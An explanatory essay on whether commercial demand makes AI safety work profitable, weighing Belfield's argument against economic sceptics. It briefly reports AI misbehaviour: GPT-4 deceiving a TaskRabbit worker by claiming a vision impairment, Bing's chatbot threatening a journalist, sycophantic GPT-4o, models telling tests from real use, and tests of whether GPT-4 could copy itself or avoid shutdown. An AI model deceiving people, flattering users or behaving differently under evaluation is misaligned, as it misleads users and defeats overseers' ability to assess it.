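# Does Market Demand for Safe AI Make Safety Work Commercially Necessary?

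## Safe behaviour, safety work and who bears the harm

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train large AI models, sell access to them, and spend money on keeping them from doing harm. People who study AI policy disagree about how far commercial incentives explain that spending. Haydn Belfield argues that developers have to make their chatbots safe because unsafe ones do not sell. Sceptics reply that markets supply too little safety, because buyers cannot see how safe a model is and much of the harm falls on people who are not customers.

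A *developer* is the company that trains a model and sells access to it. *Safe behaviour* means that an AI system's output and actions do not harm its user, the business deploying it or anyone else. *Safety work* is the training, testing, filtering, monitoring and research a company does to get such behaviour, and sometimes includes delaying a release. Customers see the behaviour but not most of the work, and a company can do a great deal of safety work and still release a system that behaves unsafely. Safety work is *commercially necessary* when a company must do it to make money, even if money is all the company cares about.

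### From text predictor to product

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international bodies, describes how developers build a general-purpose model. The developer first gathers and cleans an enormous body of text and other material. It then pre-trains the model to predict what comes next in that material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. From this the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of prejudice. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the text is a question about chest pain, the model may answer it, or it may add five more questions, as a web page might.

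Post-training turns a pretrained model into something a person can talk to. Developers train the model on examples of good answers, then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. RLHF is hard to classify as either product development or safety work, because the same ratings train a model to follow instructions, stay polite and decline a request for a bomb recipe. A developer with no interest in safety would therefore still do a lot of it. Raters may not notice a confident falsehood, so RLHF does not eliminate *hallucination*, which is false output that a model presents as fact. Because people like agreement, RLHF can also encourage *sycophancy*, a tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of truth or of their interests.

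The finished product adds software around the model, including filters that block harmful requests or answers. Before release, the developer tests the system with standard sets of problems and by *red-teaming*, in which people act as attackers and try to get harmful output from it. Some developers publish the results in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 includes tests related to chemical and biological weapons and to the automation of AI research. In the card for the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic treats the model as having capabilities relevant to making known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. That finding is of little use to a firm choosing a coding assistant. After release, the developer monitors how people use the system, fixes faults and closes the accounts of people who abuse it.

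Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, describe both the direct expense of making AI safer and the less direct commercial disadvantages. Companies have to spend money on curating data, testing systems and studying their social effects. Safety can also make a product worse in other ways, as when a self-driving car is given a lower top speed. A company that declines to build a facial recognition system on civil-liberties grounds gives up the revenue. A company that delays a release may lose the advantage of being first, though Askell and colleagues note that this advantage does not always exist, since latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes.

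Developers offer consumers an app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, free or by subscription. They also sell businesses access to the model through a software connection. A business that builds the model into its own product or service, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, is called a *deployer*. The chatbot's users may have no dealings with the developer and may not know which company trained the model. The deployer adds instructions and perhaps filters, so the two companies share the safety work, and a fault in the model can first come to light in the deployer's product.

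### Who bears the harm

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. According to its answer, a traveller could buy a ticket at full price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy ruled out claims after travel, and it refused the refund. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for the chatbot's information and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The ruling shifted the loss from the customer to the deployer. The case is good evidence about who is liable for a chatbot's promises. It is poor evidence about how often language models make false ones, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running and the conversation took place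 shortly before ChatGPT came out.

Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* describes a case in which a user suffered harm that no tribunal could undo. A 60-year-old man in Seattle who wanted a healthier alternative to table salt consulted ChatGPT, then replaced sodium chloride with sodium bromide for three months. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. When his doctors later asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from the diet, it again offered bromide, without a health warning.

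That case involved one patient and an older model, but newer systems still make dangerous mistakes, at rates that vary by product. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 respiratory questions to three chatbots in July 2026. Physicians found major safety errors in 3.3% of answers from ChatGPT-5.5, 6.0% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 10.0% from Grok 4.1. A third of the questions described emergencies, a much larger share than patients are likely to send, so the figures are more useful for comparing the products than for estimating a patient's risk of getting a dangerous answer.

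*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of OpenAI's consumer health tool shortly after its launch. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, the tool recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two when the patient needed to go to hospital at once. One asthma scenario accounted for 28 of the 33. The tool never made that mistake in another 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. A user would struggle to discover such a narrow fault by trying the product out.

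A *third party* is someone an AI system harms who is neither its buyer nor its user. Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, harmed a very large number of third parties at the start of 2026, when users asked it to undress women and children in real photographs. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, of which at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted sexualised images of men and children, put the total above three million. The users got the images they wanted, and X's head of product announced that the network had its highest engagement ever over four days of that period, though he did not mention the images and other things may have drawn the traffic.

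Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies over sexualised images in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", a way to push a lagging product to new users. The company replies that such material has no place on X or in Grok and that it adjusts its protections as abusers change tactics. These are allegations in newly filed suits, but they describe how a harm to outsiders could help sales.

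Some harms could fall on almost anyone, so their victims cannot be identified beforehand. Help with a weapon is the standard example. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that scientists had used its Claude models in five cases for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons, and that it had blocked them. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026) notes that the company could not determine whether the research was legitimate. An engineered epidemic would be a *catastrophic harm*, meaning one so large that no company could pay for it. Once the damage is enough to bankrupt a company, further damage does not increase what it pays.

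### Missing prices and hidden quality

The harm to the women in the Grok pictures is what economists call an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in the price. Askell and colleagues illustrate the idea with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a brake fault that could lengthen stopping distances. The driver chose and paid for the car, but a pedestrian had no part in the sale and so cannot press for safer brakes by refusing to buy. A company that neither pays for harm to outsiders nor earns anything by preventing it has reason to spend too little on prevention. Law can change this, because the cost is no longer external to the company once a court makes it pay.

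*Information asymmetry* is a different problem, in which the seller knows more about a product's safety than the buyer can find out. It can arise even when the buyer is the only person at risk. Developers know what went wrong during training and how a model did on internal tests, and Bengio and colleagues point out that developers keep much of this to themselves. To establish from outside that one chatbot made major safety errors three times as often as another, Xiao and colleagues needed prepared marking schemes and physicians to grade 900 answers without knowing which product had written them. A patient sees one answer, and it probably reads well. Markets usually reward quality through *willingness to pay*, the most a buyer would give for a feature, which researchers measure from real or experimental choices. Information asymmetry weakens this reward, because a buyer who cannot tell the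 safer model from the riskier one has no reason to pay more for it.

Sometimes the seller does not know about a danger either. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected in the developer's tests. Disclosure would not help in that case, because the developer does not know about the capability.

A *public good* is something that many can use without paying and without using it up. Published safety research is nearly a pure public good. For instance, researchers have shown that filtering the training data can keep a model from acquiring dangerous knowledge about biological threats. Once the method is published, any competitor can apply it, and the company that paid for the experiments gets only part of the benefit. The company could keep the method secret and sell a safer model than its rivals, but then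 the rivals' models would stay less safe.

### The profit-only test

A sharper question is whether a company that cared only about profit would do a given piece of safety work, and how much of it. Askell and colleagues also assume that companies care only about profit, but they call this a kind of "worst case scenario" and do not think real companies are like that. Employees and founders have consciences, and motives other than profit seldom conflict with safety, so a real company will usually do at least as much safety work as the imaginary one. They also warn that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can help make them so.

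Companies' behaviour alone is not enough to apply the test. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic blocked the biology research voluntarily, without legal guardrails. The company may have acted on principle, but it may equally have feared a scandal or a regulator, as a company interested only in profit would have. Better evidence comes from cases where safety and revenue conflict, or where customers show how much they will pay for safety.

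The "how much" half of the test matters as much as the "whether" half. Suppose a developer is considering three kinds of extra testing, each costing a million dollars (the figures are invented). Testing for false promises to deployers' customers would save five million dollars in contracts. Testing to stop the model from undressing strangers in images would bring in 200,000 dollars of sales and avoid an expected 1.5 million in fines. Testing to prevent help with weapons would earn nothing and avoid no fines, but would spare the rest of the world an expected 20 million in damage. A company that cared only about profit would pay for the first two and skip the third.

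People arguing about AI and markets often confuse three claims that this example separates. The weakest is that some safety work is profitable. This is true of the invented company, and it is hard to imagine a chatbot business for which it would be false. A much stronger claim is that it is profitable to do enough safety work, which means continuing until further work would cost more than the harm it prevents, whoever suffers that harm. The invented company stops well short of that point, because it declines to spend $1 million to prevent $20 million of harm. Developers' heavy spending on RLHF supports the weak claim but doesn't settle the stronger one.

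The remaining claim is that the market alone would get safety work done. Askell and colleagues list market forces, liability law and regulation as separate sources of the incentive to make products safe, and a company that cares only about profit responds to all three. The invented company's work against undressing is commercially necessary in the sense that skipping it would lose money. But sales cover only a fifth of the cost, and without the fines the company would drop the work. Market and legal incentives are not always easy to separate. An airline that has read the Moffatt ruling may insist on a more accurate chatbot, which looks to the developer like ordinary customer demand even though a tribunal helped create it.

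## The case that unsafe chatbots do not sell

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* in Vox. He wrote that many of GPT-4's most remarkable gains were in safety, and that other companies should do the same kind of work out of self-interest.

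Belfield argues that a developer who releases an unsafe chatbot soon has to take it offline, where it earns nothing, or restrict it until it is much less useful. Even after the product is gone, people remember which company released it and trust that company less. A developer who tests first can keep its product online and build a good reputation. Belfield's example is ChatGPT, which passed 100 million users without OpenAI having to withdraw it or change it much. He thinks safety was the key to its success over other companies' models, though he allows that a nice interface and word of mouth helped.

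Most of his cases are failures. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay 16 hours after releasing it, because it made racist and inflammatory statements. Meta's BlenderBot 3 started making inappropriate and untrue statements as soon as it came out in August 2022. That November Meta withdrew another model, Galactica, after three days, when it turned out to be citing academic papers that did not exist. Early in 2023 the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, also known as Sydney, told a journalist that it loved him and then threatened him. Microsoft limited the number of messages a user could exchange with it.

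Belfield contrasts these with GPT-4. OpenAI spent six months making the model safer, and on the company's internal tests it was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. OpenAI also found that, on a standard set of prompts for measuring toxic language, GPT-4 produced toxic output 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures compare two different models, not one model before and after safety work, so some of the improvement, especially in accuracy, may come from GPT-4's greater general ability.

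The figures also pose a problem for Belfield's argument. ChatGPT ran on a version of GPT-3.5 when it reached 100 million users. If OpenAI's tests are a fair guide, the most successful chatbot in the world was then more than five times as likely as GPT-4 to answer a forbidden request. Its success therefore can't show that customers required the further six months of work, though there may well be a minimum level of safety below which a chatbot fails, and ChatGPT may have been the first to reach it.

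### The four steps

Belfield recommends that other companies copy four steps from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. (He discloses that its acknowledgements include his name, and that he took no funding from OpenAI.)

The developer first removes toxic and inappropriate material from the training data. It then trains the model with RLHF and with rule-based reward models, which are automated classifiers that check an answer against a list of rules and reward the main model for answering or refusing for the right reasons. Belfield notes that RLHF sometimes makes a model overcautious, and the rules help it tell which questions to refuse and which to answer. Next, the developer offers access through an API instead of releasing the model, so that it can filter answers and watch for abuse. Finally, it pays for moderation by people and software. OpenAI used GPT-4 to build some of the classifiers that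 flag harmful output.

A company that cared only about profit would still do much of this, if only because a chatbot that refuses reasonable questions annoys paying customers. But OpenAI also describes two tests that are harder to explain by sales, because customers seem unlikely to cancel their subscriptions if either is skipped. In one, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, check whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The versions tested could not do these things. In the other, outside experts examined whether the model could help someone build unconventional weapons, and found that its information would be most useful to people without scientific training.

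### Anthropic's version

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, makes a similar argument from the seller's side. Her company gets most of its revenue from businesses, and she said in a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) published as a podcast that businesses are risk-averse and do not want a model that hallucinates more or behaves unpredictably.

She also thinks that this demand spreads safety from one company to the next. In January 2026, in Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic*, she said that businesses had chosen Anthropic's model Claude because of its guardrails, and that competitors then concluded they had to offer similar ones. Her other example was Anthropic's team for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. She said that job candidates told rival companies they would be more interested in joining if those companies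 had such a team too, and that the rivals then set them up. Research that customers never see can therefore be worth funding if it attracts good staff, an incentive that Belfield does not discuss.

Amodei has an obvious interest in saying that safety sells, and she gives no figures that separate its effect from that of Claude's other attractions. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, agrees that safety is a persuasive selling point with businesses, but says they buy Claude largely because it performs better, especially at writing code. When the same model is both safer and more capable, its sales are weak evidence of which quality the buyers were paying for.

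Her concession at Stanford is more informative, because it goes against her own case. She said safety and business were "100% in alignment" until pretty recently, but now conflict over timing. Anthropic had decided not to give all its customers Mythos, a new class of model, because it could be used for cyberwarfare and the company wanted people to patch vulnerable software first. Amodei said that customers would all have loved to use the model and that refusing them was uncomfortable. These customers were impatient with Anthropic for waiting, whereas Belfield describes customers punishing a company for releasing a model too early.

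Her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, has said more bluntly that the company is under incredible commercial pressure and that its safety work makes things "even harder for ourselves"; he thinks it does more of this work than other companies do (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). If he believed that all safety work paid for itself, he would have no reason to describe it as an extra burden.

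### Society as gatekeeper

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, made a stronger argument in 2023. He expects society as a whole, not only customers, to block a very powerful model unless its developer can show that it is *aligned*, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. He doubts that a board would release a new system, or a government allow it, if people widely believed it had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He compares this to asking a medicines regulator to approve a drug with that risk. The developer would then own an immensely valuable product that it could not use. He therefore argues that even a company that wanted only to win the race, or to beat China, should invest much more in alignment.

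The obvious objection in 2023 was that society did not seem to be paying much attention to AI. Aschenbrenner replies that the same was true of covid in February 2020, a few weeks before the United States went into lockdown. He expects the response to AI to be just as clumsy, but thinks it may well be too restrictive, which would make a convincing solution even more valuable. He also points to signs that attention was growing. Bing's outbursts had reached the front page of the *New York Times*, and people had been alarmed by a test described in GPT-4's system card. In the test, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment.

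Aschenbrenner also argues that current training methods depend on people judging what a model does, and people cannot judge 100,000 lines of code that are too complicated for them to follow. A developer might therefore build a superhuman system that was probably safe but have no way of proving it. He doubts that the public would accept such a system. If there were even a 50% chance that unproven safety would keep it off the market, he argues, a solution would be worth a great deal of money.

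If Aschenbrenner is right, alignment work is commercially necessary, but market demand is only a small part of the reason. Most of the pressure he describes comes from governments, journalists, employees and boards. That pressure works only if people recognise the danger in time. After Grok produced its sexualised images in early 2026, about ten months passed before Virginia and Oregon sued. People would presumably react faster to a threat of extinction, provided they believed in it. But a dangerous model could pass every test the public hears about, and the company would then only need to look safe to sell it.

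A thesis called "Alignment by Default Market" relies on the market much more heavily. It supposes that ordinary training techniques are not enough to align AI, but that companies competing to sell useful, reliable and harmless products will solve the problem anyway, with no regulation or special coordination. Its author estimates the chance of this at roughly 30%, with a 15% chance that ordinary techniques are enough alone, 20% that the market fails but familiar kinds of regulation succeed, and 35% that the world needs something more unusual. The first two estimates add up to a 45% chance that AI turns out aligned without government help.

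These are one person's guesses, and the author warns that the categories blur into each other. Part of the 30% may also reflect safety work that would happen without customer demand, since AI researchers don't want to build something that kills them. Still, the author takes market incentives seriously and thinks it more likely than not that they will fall short. Belfield makes a weaker claim than the thesis. He never says that the market will be enough, and he expects regulation in the United States and the EU to require safety research and testing soon.

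### Do the examples support the argument?

Belfield starts from the idea that a company has to withdraw an unsafe model, but he reports a withdrawal in only two of the four chatbot failures, Tay and Galactica. Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot online and shortened its conversations, a cheap repair. Belfield gives no figure for lost sales for any of the four.

The companies also kept taking the same kind of risk. Microsoft released Bing's chatbot seven years after Tay and, as Belfield points out, laid off its AI ethics and society team while it was promoting its new models. Meta released Galactica three months after BlenderBot 3. Belfield treats this as a failure to learn, but it could equally mean that the earlier embarrassments had done the companies very little harm.

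His evidence on reputation is also thin. He says that Meta's failures have probably made people trust it less, and cites surveys in which AI researchers and the American public ranked it the least trustworthy of the American technology companies. Those surveys date from 2021, before BlenderBot 3 or Galactica existed. They also asked whom people trusted to develop AI in the public interest, and someone may distrust a company on that question but still use its products every day.

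Bing is the strangest example on the list because its chatbot ran on GPT-4, the model Belfield holds up as the safe alternative. He offers two possible explanations. Microsoft may have used an early version that had not completed its safety training, in which case the episode is good evidence that the training makes a difference. Or the trouble may have come from connecting the model to a search engine, which let it read articles about itself and respond to them. In that case, six months of work on the model did not guarantee that another company's product built on it would be safe. Belfield counts the episode against Microsoft, not OpenAI. If the public did the same, the reputational damage fell on the company that deployed the model rather than the one that trained it.

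A bigger problem is that Belfield's examples were all public embarrassments, in which anyone could see what was wrong with the output. Testing whether unsafe products sell also requires looking at products that did harm and were popular. Daniela Amodei described some in her Stanford talk. The founders of social media companies, she said, did not set out to cause "a pandemic of eating disorders for teenage girls", but they aimed for rapid growth, and they got it. Grok is another example, since X reported record engagement while users were undressing strangers with it. So is the 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users. People quickly notice when a chatbot invents academic papers, but they may give excellent reviews to one that flatters them. Dario Amodei told Kahn that companies selling to consumers tend to end up relying on advertising, which gives them a reason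 to make their products addictive.

Belfield's list also leaves out caution that lost money. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* describes how Anthropic finished training the first Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Perrigo thinks the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Dario Amodei told him that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". Belfield presents ChatGPT's launch as a success for safety, but it was also a defeat for a more cautious competitor. Anthropic has since grown enormously, and its co-founder Jack Clark described the company's bet to Perrigo as showing that "a safer technology makes more money". That bet may still pay off over a decade, even though it looked expensive in 2022.

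OpenAI's own leaders do not seem to have expected customers to punish less careful companies. Fortune (2023) reported that in the week of GPT-4's launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned that other developers would not apply some of the safety limits that OpenAI did. The company also kept technical details of GPT-4 secret. Belfield, who defends that decision, explains that OpenAI feared a race that would lower safety standards. If safety reliably won customers, a race for customers ought to raise standards. Belfield could answer that companies often misjudge their own interests, which is presumably why he thought he had to point those interests out.

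### What became of Meta's open models

Belfield's remaining example does not fit his argument about withdrawal. In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its language model LLaMA, the numbers that make up the trained model and let anyone who has them run and alter it. Belfield called the release irresponsible. The model spread to the internet forum 4chan, where he expected people to use it to mass-produce disinformation and hate. A developer cannot take back a model that other people have copied, and a developer that gives its model away has no subscriptions to lose. Belfield's step of selling access through a software connection would have avoided the problem, but Meta would have had to give up the open release.

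He quoted a prediction by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that within a few years it would be obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That has not happened. Meta turned towards closed models for a time, but in October 2026 it released the weights of Muse Spark Open (Chen, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*). Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, rates it the strongest American open model by some margin. He writes that without it and one other new release, more than 20 open models from Chinese companies would be better than the best Western one. Whatever harm LLaMA did, it did not make open release commercially impossible for Meta or anyone else.

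Meta has become more careful, though. It reports in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because of the particular risks of open weights, and released it only after it had met the thresholds in an internal framework for the most severe risks. According to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026), Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, to itself for security and performance reasons. Meta can switch Muse Wonder off if a serious fault turns up, whereas people who have downloaded Muse Spark Open can go on using it. Customers may have contributed to this caution, but so may regulators, Meta's own staff or the wish to keep its best product away from competitors.

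## The case that markets supply too little safety

Sceptics can accept much of Belfield's argument, because the idea that unsafe products lose customers is ordinary economics. Askell and colleagues, who all gave OpenAI as their affiliation in 2019, start from the same idea. If a company knows its product is dangerous and its customers find out, either before they buy or from later accidents, those who care about safety will refuse the product or pay less for it, and the company's reputation will suffer. If markets worked well and everyone had perfect information about the expected harm, companies would invest the right amount in safety for society. Askell and colleagues think AI companies have the same incentives as other companies, but that these appear weaker.

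Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economic literature on accidents and finds that markets discipline companies much better for harming customers than for harming third parties. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks.) In some of the models Trout reviews, markets produce too much safety because companies with nearly interchangeable products compete for customers on safety. Many people could switch chatbots in a minute, so markets may not undersupply every kind of AI safety.

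### Harm to outsiders

When a court buys software to predict which defendants will reoffend, the defendants suffer if the software is biased. Askell and colleagues use this case to show how a buyer can be satisfied with a harmful product. In a newer example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a company's AI agent acts on false information that someone has planted for it to find, and the other party to the deal bears the loss.

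In a hypothetical example, a developer is considering a safety measure that costs $10 million and would prevent $40 million of expected harm. Without the measure, $6 million of that harm would fall on customers, who would notice and take $6 million of business elsewhere. The other $34 million is an externality, because it would fall on outsiders. Society would gain a net $30 million from the measure, but the developer would lose $4 million, so it declines.

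The company would change its mind if lawsuits, fines or public anger made it bear enough of the outsiders' loss. The measure has to save it another $4 million, which is about 12% of the outsiders' $34 million loss. Even a legal system that misses most losses might recover that much. But if customers notice only half of the harm to themselves, the measure saves the company just $3 million of business, and the company would have to bear 21% of the outsiders' loss. By contrast, if customers bore the whole $40 million, the company would pay for the measure even if they noticed only a quarter of the harm.

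Companies sometimes describe this problem themselves. Microsoft argued in 2018 that governments should require companies to invest in safeguards against the misuse of facial recognition. Askell and colleagues explain that a company that sincerely wanted such safeguards might still ask for a law, because the safeguards may cost more than they bring in if nobody can hold companies liable for misuse. A large company may also like rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford, so Microsoft's request is only weak evidence of its motives.

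### Buyers who cannot tell

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how good products can be driven off the market when buyers can't judge quality. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons" with faults that only the seller knows about. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a lemon will pay only what a car of average quality is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, which leaves a higher proportion of lemons for sale, and buyers then lower their offers further.

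The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose half the models on sale are carefully made, and a business would pay $100 for one of those and $60 for a carelessly made one. It can't tell them apart, so it offers the average, $80. A carefully made model costs $85 to supply and a carelessly made one $50. Careful developers would lose money at $80, so they either leave the market or stop being careful, and once buyers realise this, they offer only $60. Buyers then can't get a carefully made model, even though they would have paid more than it costs to supply.

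*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* concludes that the market under-rewards safety spending when a company has no way to signal it. A statement of principles is a poor signal because a careless company can publish one just as easily as a careful one. A demanding outside audit works better because a careless company would have to fix its faults to pass.

According to Trout, economists have found that reputation often makes up for missing information about a product's safety, but less well as the number of competitors grows or their products become more alike. Buyers can also wait to see which products go wrong. Askell and colleagues object that this leaves everyone exposed in the meantime, and that some failures may be irreversible. They add that a company overconfident about its own system may spend too little on safety, even if its customers would reward it for spending more.

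The AI market has not collapsed the way Akerlof's market for lemons can. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week. People learn a lot about a chatbot by using it, so the lemons argument applies better to faults that ordinary use doesn't reveal, such as the mistakes ChatGPT Health made about one asthma scenario, or a model's ability to help someone build a weapon.

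### Research that rivals can use

Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, said in a 2026 Treasury lecture, *The economics of human extinction*, that spending on AI capability brings private gains, while spending on safety brings largely social ones. A company that trains a better coding model sells more subscriptions, but the safety research it publishes is a public good that also helps its rivals.

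Suppose the $10 million measure from the earlier example is a research project whose results would be worth $6 million to each of four competing developers. The results would be worth $24 million in total, but any developer that paid for the project alone would lose $4 million. If the four split the cost equally, each would pay $2.5 million and come out $3.5 million ahead. But each would gain even more if the other three paid, so the project may never start. These figures also hold only if the research is worth as much to a company when its rivals have it. If its main value is in winning customers from those rivals, most of that value disappears once everyone can use it.

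Competition can also make this worse by leaving each company with fewer sales from which to recover the cost of safety research. Trout points out that a company has to pay for this research before it sells anything, and that the cost is much the same whether it has a thousand customers or a million.

Car insurers got round the problem by setting up a joint institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout explains that three large insurers with 80% of the market could cooperate much more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers. Insurers also pay out less when people have fewer accidents, so they get back some of what they spend. Trout would like a specialised insurer to do the same for catastrophic AI risks, but doesn't expect one to appear unless governments make developers buy the insurance.

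Leigh's division between capability and safety fits RLHF poorly, because RLHF improves both. It better fits work that protects the public but does little for the product, such as research on controlling systems far more capable than today's.

### Harm that comes late or leaves no trail

According to Bengio and colleagues, companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is thinly spread, delayed or hard to trace. A decline in people's trust in what they read online is all three. Each reader loses a little, the decline takes years, and no one can say how much each company's model contributed. Even if the total loss is enormous, few people have enough at stake to sue or switch chatbots over it.

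Sometimes the victim doesn't know that anything has happened. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a system that draws a false conclusion about someone's character or habits. The person may lose an opportunity as a result and never learn why. Even a victim who finds out may not know whom to blame, because the developer, the deployer and the user each contributed to what the system did.

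Delay weakens the incentive to invest in safety even when customers bear the loss and will eventually trace it to the right company. A business that wants a 15% return each year treats a $6 million loss ten years from now like a loss of about $1.5 million today. The executives who made the decision may have left by then. People not yet born have even less influence because, as Leigh says in the Australian Treasury lecture, they cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue.

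### Damage larger than the company

Dean Ball thinks companies have "little incentive" to prevent catastrophes if doing so costs them real money now, though he is an unlikely ally for people who want more regulation. He worked on the US government's AI Action Plan and, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team. *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (Stout, 2026) describes a post in which he weighs dangers that are hard to dismiss against a strong case for not regulating AI broadly in advance.

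*AI Safety Is Underfunded by Design* (Baker, 2026) quotes Ball's example of an attacker who uses one of Anthropic's models to do $5 trillion of damage. Ball values Anthropic at $800 billion. A court could order the company to pay the full $5 trillion, but the first $800 billion would wipe it out, and the remaining $4.2 trillion would make no difference to its owners.

Suppose a safeguard would reduce the chance of this attack by 1 in 10,000. It would be worth $500 million to society ($5 trillion divided by 10,000) but at most $80 million to the company. If the safeguard cost $100 million, the company would turn it down, even though the benefit to society is five times the cost.

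Baker thinks "little incentive" is too vague, since the company has a substantial incentive and the shortfall can be calculated. He puts the company's incentive at $40 million, reasoning that a $400 billion judgment would be enough to bankrupt it, so larger claims have no further effect. But if a judgment that size destroys the company, its owners lose the full $800 billion it is worth, and $80 million is the better figure.

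Baker also allows for the fact that the first precautions usually achieve the most. His results fit a curve on which every $20 million spent cuts the remaining risk to a tenth. Starting from a 1 in 10,000 chance of the attack, the curve gives these amounts:

| Whose losses count | Largest possible loss | Spending that makes sense | Expected damage to society that remains |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone's | $5 trillion | $35 million | $9 million |
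| The company's | $800 billion | $19 million | $54 million |
| The company's, with Baker's lower limit | $400 billion | $13 million | $109 million |

(Baker gives $122 million for the last figure, apparently because he adds the company's spending to the damage.) With $800 billion to lose, the company has less than a sixth of society's incentive but spends more than half of what society would want. It buys the most effective precautions first and stops too soon, leaving six times as much expected damage as there should be. A different curve would change the spending, but the conclusion that a company can do a lot and still leave most of the avoidable danger in place depends less on the details.

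The company's incentive is even weaker when a precaution limits the damage instead of making the attack less likely. At the same 1 in 10,000 odds, a safeguard that halved the damage to $2.5 trillion would be worth $250 million to society but nothing to the owners, who would be ruined either way. All these figures assume that a court would hold the developer liable, and not only the attacker.

In other industries, companies seem to take less care when they could not pay for the harm they might do. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong signs of this, and one found that compulsory insurance can help. Trout notes that for companies with considerable assets, the problem matters only in a large disaster. Trout also finds that other problems distort the decisions of frontier AI developers, including research that benefits rivals and the overconfidence of founders. For the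 largest disasters, an article in Lawfare proposes making frontier developers jointly liable for whatever one of them could not pay, which would also give them a reason to watch each other.

### How strong the evidence is

Bengio and colleagues include market failure among four kinds of challenge that make AI risks hard to manage. They call sexual images made without a person's consent a typical market failure. They are more cautious about whether AI companies as a whole spend too little on safety, writing that market dynamics "may create a mismatch" between companies' incentives and the best level of safety for society. They don't estimate the size of this mismatch in their discussion of market failure.

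Bengio and colleagues also note that companies do some safety work voluntarily. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models. Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence on how well such measures work in the long run. Like Askell and colleagues, they warn that a company that delays a release may lose business. However, UChicago Harris (2026) reports on a new economic model in which competition can push either way.

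So the theory gives good reasons to expect a shortfall, especially in protection for outsiders, but it doesn't show how large it is. Estimating its size would require measuring the harm that further safety work would prevent and comparing it with the cost of that work. For catastrophes that have never happened, any such measurement is largely guesswork.

### Danger as a brake

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, doubts that accidents with an unsafe technology will usually do the world lasting harm. People fly, for example, only if the benefits outweigh the risk of dying in a crash, so they are better off on average even though some of them die. A technology's accidents can therefore make the world much worse only if they endanger people who don't use it. This part of the argument supports the sceptics, because it makes externalities essential to the problem.

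Garfinkel argues that even these externalities tend to be self-limiting, because the more dangerous a technology is, the less reason anyone has to build or use it. Everyone involved also has some incentive to fix the faults, which he sees as largely a matter of engineering, so the danger to outsiders should shrink over time.

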